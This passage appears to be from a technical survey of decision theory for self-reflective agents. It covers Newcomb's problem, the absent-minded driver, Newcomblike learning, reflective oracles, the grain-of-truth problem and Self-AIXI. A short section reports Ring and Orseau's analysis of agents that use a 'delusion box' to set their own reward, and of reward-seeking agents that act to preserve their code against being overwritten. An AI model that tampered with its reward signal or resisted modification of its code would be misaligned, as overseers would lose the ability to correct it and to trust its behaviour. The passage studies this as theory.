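This construction relies on the assumptions that selves disagree, that savings rules can jump, and that the horizon is infinite. In an earlier abstract, Krusell and Smith say that the question has a well-defined answer when the horizon is finite, but that when it is infinite they cannot rule out that two identical people in identical situations decide differently. The wider problem may not depend on jumps. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) analyses smooth equilibria in continuous time, and its results suggest that the long-run level of wealth is indeterminate there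 too.

### Choosing among the equilibria

The path with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on shows how hard it is to select one equilibrium. If each self cares only about the present step and the next, it waits for the larger reward when it expects its successor to leave, and leaves immediately when it expects its successor to wait. There are therefore exactly two equilibria, one in which the agent leaves at odd-numbered steps and one in which it leaves at even-numbered steps.

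Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between these equilibria because it moves first. By waiting, it would select the one in which the second self leaves and earns 2/3. But the second self could reason the same way and wait for the third self to earn 3/4. If every self used this argument, the agent would never leave, just like the naive agent.

Another approach is to keep only equilibria that are limits of finite-horizon ones. In some savings models this leaves a single solution, but here it leaves both equilibria. Backward induction gives the one with odd exits if the last reward comes at an odd-numbered step, and the other if it comes at an even-numbered step, so each is a limit of finite-horizon equilibria.

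Lattimore and Hutter list the choice between equilibria as an open question and see it as a reason to use time-consistent discounting. If the first self can bind its successor, this choice does not arise on this path. The first self waits and names a successor that leaves at the second step, because 2/3 is the most it can get within the two steps it cares about.

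## Environments that predict, read or rewrite the agent

Many ordinary environments, like the customer who pays double to any machine named Buyer, respond to more than what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen. Careful days bring fewer accidents but slightly longer journeys, and careful driving looks better in the data. But if the car then drives carefully every day, people find out and start to cut in front of it. Its journeys become much longer than when it chose at random, and some of the safety gain disappears.

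Bell and colleagues model such cases as **Newcomblike decision processes**, in which rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. For a single decision, write u(a, π) for the utility of taking action a when the agent's policy is π. Then

Q(π, a) = E[ u(a, π) ]

A policy π that randomises is self-consistent if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest Q(π, a), which is what action a would earn if everyone still expected π. Bell and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition **strongly ratifiable**. The name comes from ratificationism, the philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best ones given that the agent has made that decision.

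The earlier proof that self-consistent policies are optimal relies on comparing all policies in the same environment. Here, changing the policy also changes how the environment responds, so the proof no longer works.

### Differing from a forecast and matching it

Suppose an agent chooses A or B and earns 1 if its choice differs from a forecast. The forecaster knows the agent's policy but cannot predict its coin tosses, so it forecasts A with the same probability, p, with which the agent chooses A. Choosing A then earns 1−p on average, and choosing B earns p. An agent that always chooses one option would therefore do better with the other. Only when p is 1/2 do both choices earn the same, so that the agent cannot gain by switching. This policy earns 1/2 on average, the most that any policy can. Philosophers call this problem Death in Damascus, after a story in which a man will die if he is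 in the same city as Death tomorrow, and Death has already predicted where he will go.

If the forecaster can also predict the coin, no policy passes. There may also be no solution when the environment reacts abruptly to changes in the policy. Suppose it pays 1 for B if the agent's probability of choosing A is at least one half, and 1 for A otherwise. Whichever side of one half that probability is on, the best response to the resulting rewards is to always choose the action that puts it on the other side, so no policy passes. Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point argument, of a kind discussed in the next section, to prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

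Now suppose the agent earns 2 if forecast and action are both A, 1 if both are B, and 0 otherwise. Choosing A earns 2p and choosing B earns 1−p. "Always A" passes the test and is worth 2. "Always B" also passes, though it is worth only 1, because an agent that switched to A while the forecast was still B would earn nothing. At p = 1/3 both actions earn 2/3, so choosing A with probability 1/3 passes as well. The value of a policy is

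V(p) = 2p² + (1−p)²

which is lowest at p = 1/3. The worst policy of all is therefore self-consistent. An agent that always chooses B could escape by naming a successor that always chooses A, provided it did so before the forecaster looked.

### Newcomb's problem

In a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A forecaster has already predicted the agent's choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left the box empty if it didn't.

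Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that the forecaster fills the opaque box with the same probability. Then

Q(one box) = 1,000,000p

Q(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the policy's probability p of taking one box, so always taking both is the only self-consistent policy. The forecaster expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets 1,000. But the value of a policy is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1−p), which is highest at p = 1, when the agent always takes one box and gets 1,000,000.

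The forecaster need not be very accurate for this to matter. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller sums, 10 for the opaque box and 1 for the other, and finds that always taking one box is the best policy once accuracy exceeds 55%. With the original sums, the threshold is 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists accept the result of the self-consistency test. They argue that the forecaster has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 if the box is full, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. They grant that people who take one box end up richer. In their view, the forecaster has rewarded those people for being disposed to choose badly, and by the time an agent faces the boxes it is too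 late to acquire that disposition.

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what the agent should expect to receive, given that it acts that way. If the forecaster is right 99% of the time, someone who takes one box can expect $990,000 and someone who takes both can expect $11,000. Evidential decision theorists use these figures even though the act is only a sign of what the box contains, not a cause of it.

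On the **policy-level** view, the agent should choose a rule instead of an act. The forecaster's model of the agent follows the same rule as the agent, so the rule determines both the forecast and the action. The best rule is to take one box. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory works this way. Aryal and colleagues prefer this reasoning. They object that evidential theorists reach the right answer without modelling the causes correctly, and could go wrong in similar problems.

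The evidential and policy-level views disagree when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the forecaster puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing the million. An evidential agent that saw the million would take both boxes, because its choice would give it no further evidence about what they contain. The forecaster predicts this and leaves the second box empty. An agent that follows the best policy takes only the second box and gets the million.

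### The successor a causal decision theorist would build

Suppose the causal theorist can choose its successor before the forecaster makes its forecast. This choice causally affects what goes into the opaque box. A successor that takes one box will get 1,000,000, while the causal theorist itself would get 1,000, so the causal theorist does not choose itself. Theorem 16 does not apply because the forecast depends on which successor the causal theorist chooses.

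Once the forecaster has acted, naming a successor that takes one box loses 1,000 and gains nothing. The causal theorist's ideal successor therefore takes both boxes if the forecast came from an earlier reading of the original agent, but only one if the forecaster examined the agent after the change, even if the two forecasters are equally accurate.

The successor must also rank policies by what they earn when the forecaster has read them, and keep doing so after the forecast. If it returned to the causal rule in front of the boxes, it would take both, and the forecaster would foresee that. An evidential theorist has a similar reason to replace itself before the version with two transparent boxes. A policy-level agent has no reason to replace itself in either version, since it already follows the rule that does best when the forecaster responds to the agent's behaviour.

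### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can create the same kind of dependence without a forecaster. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and at the second he will not remember having passed the first. All he can choose is a probability p of continuing, which applies at every junction he reaches. The plan is worth

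V(p) = 4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

When he reaches a junction, the driver has to consider which one it is. He always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second with probability p, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1+p). With the best plan, this is 3/5. If he holds his behaviour at the other junction fixed, his two actions score

Q(exit) = 4p/(1+p)

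Q(continue) = (4−2p)/(1+p)

At p = 2/3 both equal 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This agreement holds because continuing scores higher than exiting by (4−6p)/(1+p), where the numerator is the slope of V and the denominator is the average number of junctions he meets. Continuing therefore looks better at the junction exactly when a higher p would improve the plan, and the two actions tie exactly where V is flat.

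Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, in general, a plan satisfies the causal condition at every decision point exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Every best plan therefore satisfies the causal condition, but other plans can satisfy it too. Suppose the agent in the matching problem has to match an earlier choice it has forgotten, instead of a forecast. The value is again 2p² + (1−p)², and the worst plan satisfies the condition because the curve is also flat at its lowest point.

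The condition is reliable only for small changes of plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes the causal calculation as a first-order approximation that can give unreasonable values far from the current plan. For the driver, the slope of V is zero at p = 2/3, so the approximation around that plan gives every other p the same value, 4/3. This includes always exiting, which is actually worth 0.

The first-order result explains why Newcomb's problem has a different answer. Its test counts what the agent's choice earns in front of the boxes but leaves out what the same policy earns through the forecast. Suppose instead that the forecaster simulates the agent, and that the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation but cares only about the real payout. In the simulation, taking one box adds 1,000,000 to that payout. In front of the real boxes, taking both adds 1,000. Since the agent is equally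 likely to be in either position, taking one box is the only self-consistent policy, even for a causal theorist.

### A dispute at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the driver should treat his choice at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he keeps his belief of 3/5 but assumes that the p he picks now will also apply at the next junction. He then wants to lower p from 2/3 to 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise this way continues with probability p = 4/9. It is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he would get from p = 2/3.

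Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny the paradox. They hold that a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, and that he can coordinate his choices at the two junctions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

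The reply also contains a test that amounts to choosing a successor. A program works out the driver's strategy at each junction. Before carrying out the result, he can erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program follows the best plan and the driver believes that he kept it at any earlier junction. Keeping it now is worth 1.6, but a replacement that continues with probability 1/3 is worth

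3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8

So the best plan passes the test for single actions but fails the test for successors. Yet a driver who accepts such offers will accept at the first junction, which lowers the value of his whole trip from 4/3 to 1. The figure of 1.8 is misleading because the calculation counts twice any trip that passes both junctions, although the driver receives the payoff only once.

Tewolde and colleagues' account suggests that the plan to exit with probability 5/9 comes from combining evidential decision theory with beliefs that count every visit to a junction. Those beliefs work with causal decision theory, which holds the other visits fixed. Evidential decision theory lets the other visits change too, so it needs beliefs that count each trip once. Every trip reaches a junction, so reaching one gives the driver no evidence about how the trip will end. He should therefore value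 each p at V(p), which again leads him to 2/3.

Wei Dai's online post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver does not remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. It also points to a weakness in Aumann and colleagues' approach. If the driver cannot randomise, his best plan is to always continue, which is worth 1. But a driver with this plan thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so he expects 2 from exiting and only 1 from continuing. Always exiting fails too, so no plan available to him satisfies their approach.

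Even the rule that a best plan passes has exceptions. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs a case in which the rule fails by relaxing the assumption that the driver's information sorts his decision points into separate groups. For example, a driver could recognise the first junction when he is there but be unable to rule it out when he reaches the second.

For larger problems, a planner may have to settle for a plan that satisfies the junction condition. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that looks for the best plan failed on all but tiny problems. Methods that look only for plans satisfying the junction condition handled much larger ones. The fastest of these were regret-matching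 algorithms, which give more weight to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds.

### What value-learning agents can converge to

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn action values from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for every action, the policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable. Under any other policy, some action would earn more given the current forecast, and the agent would learn this and choose that action more often.

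In Newcomb's problem, an agent that keeps experimenting can therefore only converge to taking both boxes. At every stage, its trials with both boxes earn more than its trials with one. As it takes both more often, the forecaster fills the opaque box less often, which lowers the reward from the two actions by the same amount.

An agent that experiments less only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it keeps taking earn the same. Every deterministic policy meets this condition. If an agent stopped trying the two-box option early enough, it could therefore keep taking one box, though only by luck.

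In some problems the best policy fails even the weaker condition. Bell and colleagues give an example in which the first of two actions always earns 1 more than the second, but the rewards for both fall by up to 25 as the probability of choosing the first moves away from one half. The best policy chooses the first action with probability 0.505. A value learner cannot settle on this policy, because it will always learn that the first action earns more.

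Some learners never settle. An **ε-greedy** agent takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices, so it never chooses A and B with equal probability. When it has to differ from the forecast, it keeps switching between them. **Softmax** agents, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates, do better. Bell and colleagues simulated them in a version of Death in Damascus where going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. The agents reliably learned the best policy, which goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, as long as their randomness faded slowly.

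Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which softmax agents almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, but learning pushes an agent near that policy away from it. They suspect that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent and the reward is −10 for a loss and 1 for a win. In their simulations of this game, ε-greedy agents cycled through the moves, staying longer with each one as time went on.

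Even when the policy never converges, the share of time the agent spends on each action may converge. For agents that become nearly deterministic at each step, all actions that keep a lasting share must earn the same reward when played all the time. When the agent has to differ from the forecast, "always A" and "always B" both earn 0, so it can alternate between A and B indefinitely. In the matching problem, "always A" earns 2 and "always B" earns 1, so no stable mixture of the two is possible, but the agent may still get stuck on B.

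Aryal and colleagues extend this work with an agent that scores whole policies. It tries a range of probabilities for each action, calculates the reward each policy would get once the forecaster has responded to it, and follows the best policy. It earned the highest possible average reward in Newcomb's problem at every level of forecaster accuracy, and behaved optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the matching problem. The agent is infra-Bayesian, which means that when it cannot assign probabilities to some possibilities, it judges each policy by the worst of them. This feature has no effect in Newcomb's problem, because the agent knows the payoffs and the forecaster's accuracy from the start, so the improvement comes from scoring policies instead of actions.

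An agent that didn't know how the forecaster responds would have to learn this from experience. Bell and colleagues suggest learning a function that predicts the value of any policy. This would in principle avoid the failures of value learning, but they are unsure how practical it is. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing an agent in many environments that simulate the agent and react to what it would have done. They argue that an agent can do well on average across such environments only by reflecting on its own behaviour.

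### Code that the environment reads or overwrites

The forecasters described so far respond to what the agent would do, but an environment that reads the agent's code can also respond to how that code is written. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. The agent cannot get more reward by making better decisions, though a copy of it with one irrelevant line of code added would get 1 at every step.

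If the agent can choose its successor, it can add that line and then leave its code alone. Another environment might pay 1 only when the code had just changed. It would give nothing to a policy that never modified itself, but would reward two programs that each named the other as successor. But for every environment that excludes one agent, there is another that pays only that agent. Orseau and Ring's example therefore rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but it does not show that any particular agent does badly on average.

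Ring and Orseau add a **delusion box** to environments that can also overwrite the agent's code. The box lets the agent alter its own percepts before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent whose code cannot be changed will use the box to set its reward to 1 forever. It will do so no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2−r), where r is the average reward it would otherwise earn. If r is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

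An agent with such a box can lose the reward it gives itself if the environment can overwrite its code. Ring and Orseau analyse a special case in which the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The box changes the reward signal but lets other information through. The original program can always give itself a reward of 1, and the simpleton never does, so the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. A reward-seeking agent that knows its environment therefore behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

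Ring and Orseau think real reward-seeking agents with access to such a box could behave this way under reasonable circumstances. But their argument depends on the replacement being incompetent. If any program the environment could install also kept the reward at 1, the reward-seeking agent would be indifferent to the change, while the survival agent would still resist it.

Protecting its code can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose a survival agent suspects that a certain action will delete its program for one step. If it considers this likely enough, it will never try the action again, so it will never find out whether the suspicion was wrong.

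An agent that seeks correct predictions can use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, but then it no longer sees threats to its code. An agent that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, because altered percepts would teach it nothing about the world outside. It still protects its code, which it needs to choose informative actions. It does not become a survival agent, because intact code alone does not bring it new knowledge.

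## How reflective oracles supply a fixed point

A self-consistent policy takes the action that scores best given that the same policy will choose all later actions. To follow this definition literally, an agent would have to work out what it will do and then act on the answer, which no program can do in general. Suppose a predictor could read any program and correctly report whether it will output 0 or 1. Kleene's recursion theorem then lets someone write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite of the result, so the predictor would be wrong about that program.

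Predicting probabilities instead of outputs does not remove the problem. Suppose the predictor reports the exact probability that a program outputs 1. A program could look up this probability for itself, then output 0 if it is above one half and 1 otherwise. The report would be wrong either way, because the true probability would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Two programs that try to predict each other face the same obstacle. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two deterministic programs that play this game and know each other's code. If both predicted correctly, whichever was going to lose would switch, so no pair of choices is stable. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. Even a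 halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will stop, would not help, because it gives no answers about programs that consult the oracle.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a different imaginary device, the **reflective oracle**, O. A query to it consists of a program M and a threshold p, and the answer indicates whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and may itself query O. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

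P(M outputs 1) > p ⟹ O(M, p) = 1

P(M outputs 1) < p ⟹ O(M, p) = 0

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or pick one at random with any odds. Its answers to separate calls are independent, so repeating a query does not reveal the next answer.

Now let M be the program that queries O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1−q. There are three cases:

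- If q is below 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always return 1, which would make q equal to 1.
- If q is above 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always return 0, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules permit any odds, including these.

So every reflective oracle returns 1 with probability 0.5 on this query. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7.

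A program can estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision by querying one threshold after another. But it cannot establish that this probability lies exactly on a threshold, which it would have to do to refute the oracle.

### Why such an oracle exists

In the existence proof, each candidate is a pair of infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 to each query. The second gives the probability that each program will output 1 from each state it could be in during its run. Each candidate is a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. The cube is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of its points also lies in it, and compact, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of being closed and bounded.

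Every candidate has a set of allowed revisions. The revised oracle entry for (M, p) is 1 if the candidate's probability for M is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. Each revised program entry comes from running the program for one step. After an ordinary step, the entry is the candidate's number for the state the program reaches. After a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the average of the candidate's numbers for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the program stops, the entry is its output.

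A candidate that is one of its own allowed revisions describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a candidate exists if two conditions hold. First, each candidate's set of allowed revisions must be non-empty, closed and convex. Second, the revisions must have a **closed graph**, meaning that if a sequence of candidates converges and a sequence of their allowed revisions also converges, the limit of the revisions is allowed for the limit of the candidates. The sets are convex because each entry is either fixed at one value or free to take any value in an interval, so the average of two allowed revisions is also allowed.

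The proof requires the oracle to be able to randomise at the threshold. For the program that does the opposite, the revised value of q is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is above it. At 1/2 it can be anything from 0 to 1, so q = 1/2 is a fixed point. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the revised value there could only be 0 or 1. The set {0, 1} is not convex, and the revised value would never equal q. Requiring a fair coin at every threshold would also fail, because the graph of revised values would no longer be closed and the program with threshold 0.3 would have no fixed point.

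Bell and colleagues' result about ratifiable policies relies on similar reasoning. The set of best responses is convex because any mixture of tied best actions is also a best response, and the best-response map has a closed graph when rewards vary continuously with the policy.

### From the oracle to a self-consistent agent

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

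(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent's whole program is A = O(E, 1/2). In the paper's example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these amounts have utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions compares them two at a time and keeps the better one.

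To produce its output, E simulates the world after each action, and that world may contain other agents of the same kind. Simulating them doesn't cause an endless regress, because each one makes a single oracle call and stops. If E also uses A to choose the agent's own later actions, A is a self-consistent policy. When the future is endless but discounted, programs with access to the oracle can approximate the action values to any precision, which is enough to give E the right odds.

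Fallenstein and colleagues prove that several such agents in one game play a **Nash equilibrium**, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time. This randomness comes from the oracle, not from a coin toss in the agents' code. The oracle has to answer at random because the two actions have the same expected payoff.

### Which fixed point the oracle selects

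Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two agents play the earlier matching problem with each other instead of with a forecaster. With one oracle, both choose A and earn 2, while with another, both choose B and earn 1. A third gives the mixed solution, which is worse still. The agents run the same code in all three cases. With the second oracle, neither agent can gain by choosing A alone, so better reasoning by either one would not improve the outcome.

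*Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, an online post, proposes restricting the choice to cooperative oracles, which would pick a **Pareto-optimal** fixed point, one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Each player in the example cooperates with the same probability as the other instead of maximising, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. A cooperative oracle would pick probability 1, so both would cooperate.

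If all possible programs count, however, every fixed point is Pareto-optimal, because for any player there is a program with the opposite preferences. The proposal therefore considers only the programs that a computation depends on. It cannot make utility-maximising agents cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only fixed point.

A bad fixed point can also arise in an infinite sequence of successors. In *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox*, each agent must press a button unless it is certain that a later agent will. A program Bᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses, and otherwise copies the oracle's prediction for Bᵢ₊₁. In any consistent solution, every Bᵢ outputs 1 with certainty. If Bᵢ had a lower probability of outputting 1, so would Bᵢ₊₁, but then agent i would have to press, which would make Bᵢ output 1. Yet nobody ever pressing is also consistent,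 because each program can output 1 by copying the oracle's correct prediction for the next program. The undiscounted button problem had the same defect, because each value was justified only by the next one.

### The grain-of-truth problem

So far, the agents have known each other's programs. Players who must learn about each other need beliefs that allow for what the others actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game who act optimally on their beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium if those beliefs contain a **grain of truth**, for example by giving positive probability to every strategy actually in play. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

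It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief over the class. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. The class of all computable strategies also lacks it, because a player whose belief covers all of them generally needs more computing power than any of them has.

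Adding an ordinary oracle recreates the same problem for programs that use the oracle. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), for any deterministic oracle, the best predictor of the programs that use it gives probabilities that such programs can approach in the limit but cannot compute.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, fix one reflective oracle and take every strategy that a randomised program can compute with its help. Some programs never stop and so do not define a proper strategy, but the oracle's fixed point gives even these programs definite probabilities. A weighted mixture of all the strategies can then serve as a player's belief, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the class contains a strategy that can serve as this belief. A program with the oracle can approximate each action's value under this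 belief. Approximation cannot settle exact ties, so the player uses the oracle to compare the actions, as agent A did. The best response is therefore in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues use this class to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The 2016 paper had suggested this was possible but did not construct the players' beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues' players know their own payoffs and see every move, and they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, even though a player who maximises expected utility never has a positive reason to randomise.

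A grain of truth is not enough when the players do not know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each believes that departing from its pattern will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither experiments. The first player never discovers that it would win every round by always showing heads.

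Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player using it picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, then for any ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players do not initially know that other players exist. But they generally do not learn what others would do after histories that do not occur in play, so they can still act poorly after those histories.

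### Why the impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have a certain combination of desirable properties. One is that for every randomised strategy, the class includes a deterministic one whose every action has at least some fixed probability under the randomised strategy. Wyeth and colleagues' class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about program number t and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a numbered program, and the two strategies always differ at the step with that number.

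Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. If small random amounts from a continuous range are added to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, two actions almost never tie exactly in value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not cover arbitrary real-valued changes. Within the class, the probabilities that the oracle gives to non-halting programs affect the players' beliefs and can create exact ties. This answers the objection, but convergence in such games then depends on ties that only the oracle can produce.

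### What limit-computability provides

A quantity is **limit-computable** if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They number all the queries. At stage k, their program makes a table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and checks it by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If the table passes, the program tries to extend it to stage k+1. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

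Rounding a true reflective oracle gives an infinite sequence of tables that pass, so the search never runs out of options. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to it only finitely many times, and its choice there eventually stops changing. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable, and so are the strategies that converge to equilibrium. In the wider class of environments that AIXI considers, optimal policies are generally not limit-computable.

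The guarantee is weak for an agent with a deadline because it gives no error bound at any particular time, and later backtracking could reverse an answer the agent has already acted on. The search is also impractically large, with 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible tables at stage 10.

No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle outright, because a program could then compute the oracle's answer to a query about itself and do the opposite. A reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle for a similar reason. If it could, programs with access to it could compute the answers of Leike and colleagues' limit-computable oracle, including those about themselves, and do the opposite.

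Restricted versions of reflective oracles are computable. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a list of n queries about programs that each make at most B oracle calls, all from the same list. They show that any Nash equilibrium of a certain game with n(2B+1) players supplies suitable answers. Ten queries with up to three calls each require a game with 70 players. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* sketches an oracle that covers only programs with short running times. It tightens the limits along each chain of queries, because if programs were only limited separately, a chain could gain more and more time and eventually find the output of any program that halts. The proposal is preliminary, and a commenter noted that its existence proof was not rigorous. Even this weaker oracle would require a lot of computation, because it could solve problems that normally require searching through a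 vast number of possibilities.

The players in all these convergence results also share one oracle. In the matching game, if one player used the oracle that leads to A and the other the one that leads to B, they would fail to match and earn nothing. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for separate players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. They consider the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment, and the environment need not consult the oracle at all.

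## Agents that predict their own future actions

AIXI never has to predict itself, because it plans its later actions. It forecasts the next percept with a weighted average of all the computable environments on its list:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha)

The sum runs over the environments ν. After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | ha)/ξ(e | ha), so an environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than ξ did. AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q, assuming that it will act as well as possible at every later step. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value under ξ, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. AIXI has to search exhaustively through possible futures, starting from scratch at every step.

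Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace this search with learning. It forecasts percepts as AIXI does, but it also has a self-model, ζ, which forecasts its own actions with a weighted average of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

The weights ω change with each action that the agent takes, just as the weights w change with each percept. Self-AIXI's policy, πS, is

πS(h) = argmax over a of Q(ζ, h, a)

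where ξ supplies the percepts.

### One step, and then the next

Suppose the workshop machine can keep its old tool, worth 10, or buy a new one. It gives probability 0.8 to the new tool being sound, in which case the tool earns 2 a step. It gives probability 0.2 to the tool being faulty and earning nothing. Its self-model gives weight 0.75 to a version of Keeper, which would use the new tool, and 0.25 to a version of Idler, which would not. Both versions buy tools very rarely and at the same rate, so keeping the old tool is worth about 10 under either.

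Buying is worth 18 if the tool is sound and the machine behaves like Keeper, and 0 otherwise. The Q-value of buying is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 × 18 = 10.8, and the machine buys. At the next step, using the tool scores higher than idling, so the machine uses it. Idler predicted that the machine would idle, so it loses all its weight. Earning 2 also rules out a faulty tool, and the machine now values its future at 20.

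Repeating such steps resembles **policy iteration**, which applies policy improvement over and over, as in the steps from Idler to Keeper to Buyer. Each time Self-AIXI maximises, it improves slightly on its self-model. The improved action enters the history, the self-model learns to predict it, and the next maximisation starts from a better prediction. Catt and colleagues see the same process in game-playing programs such as MuZero, which learn to predict the moves their own search selects.

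Self-AIXI's self-model learns only from situations that actually occur, whereas policy iteration improves the action in every situation on each round.

### The convergence theorem

In their main theorem, Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's. On average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces, V*(h) − V(πS, h) tends to 0, where both values use the forecasts of ξ. The theorem requires the true environment to be on the agent's list, πS to be among the policies in the agent's self-model, and a condition that they call **sensible off-policy** to hold.

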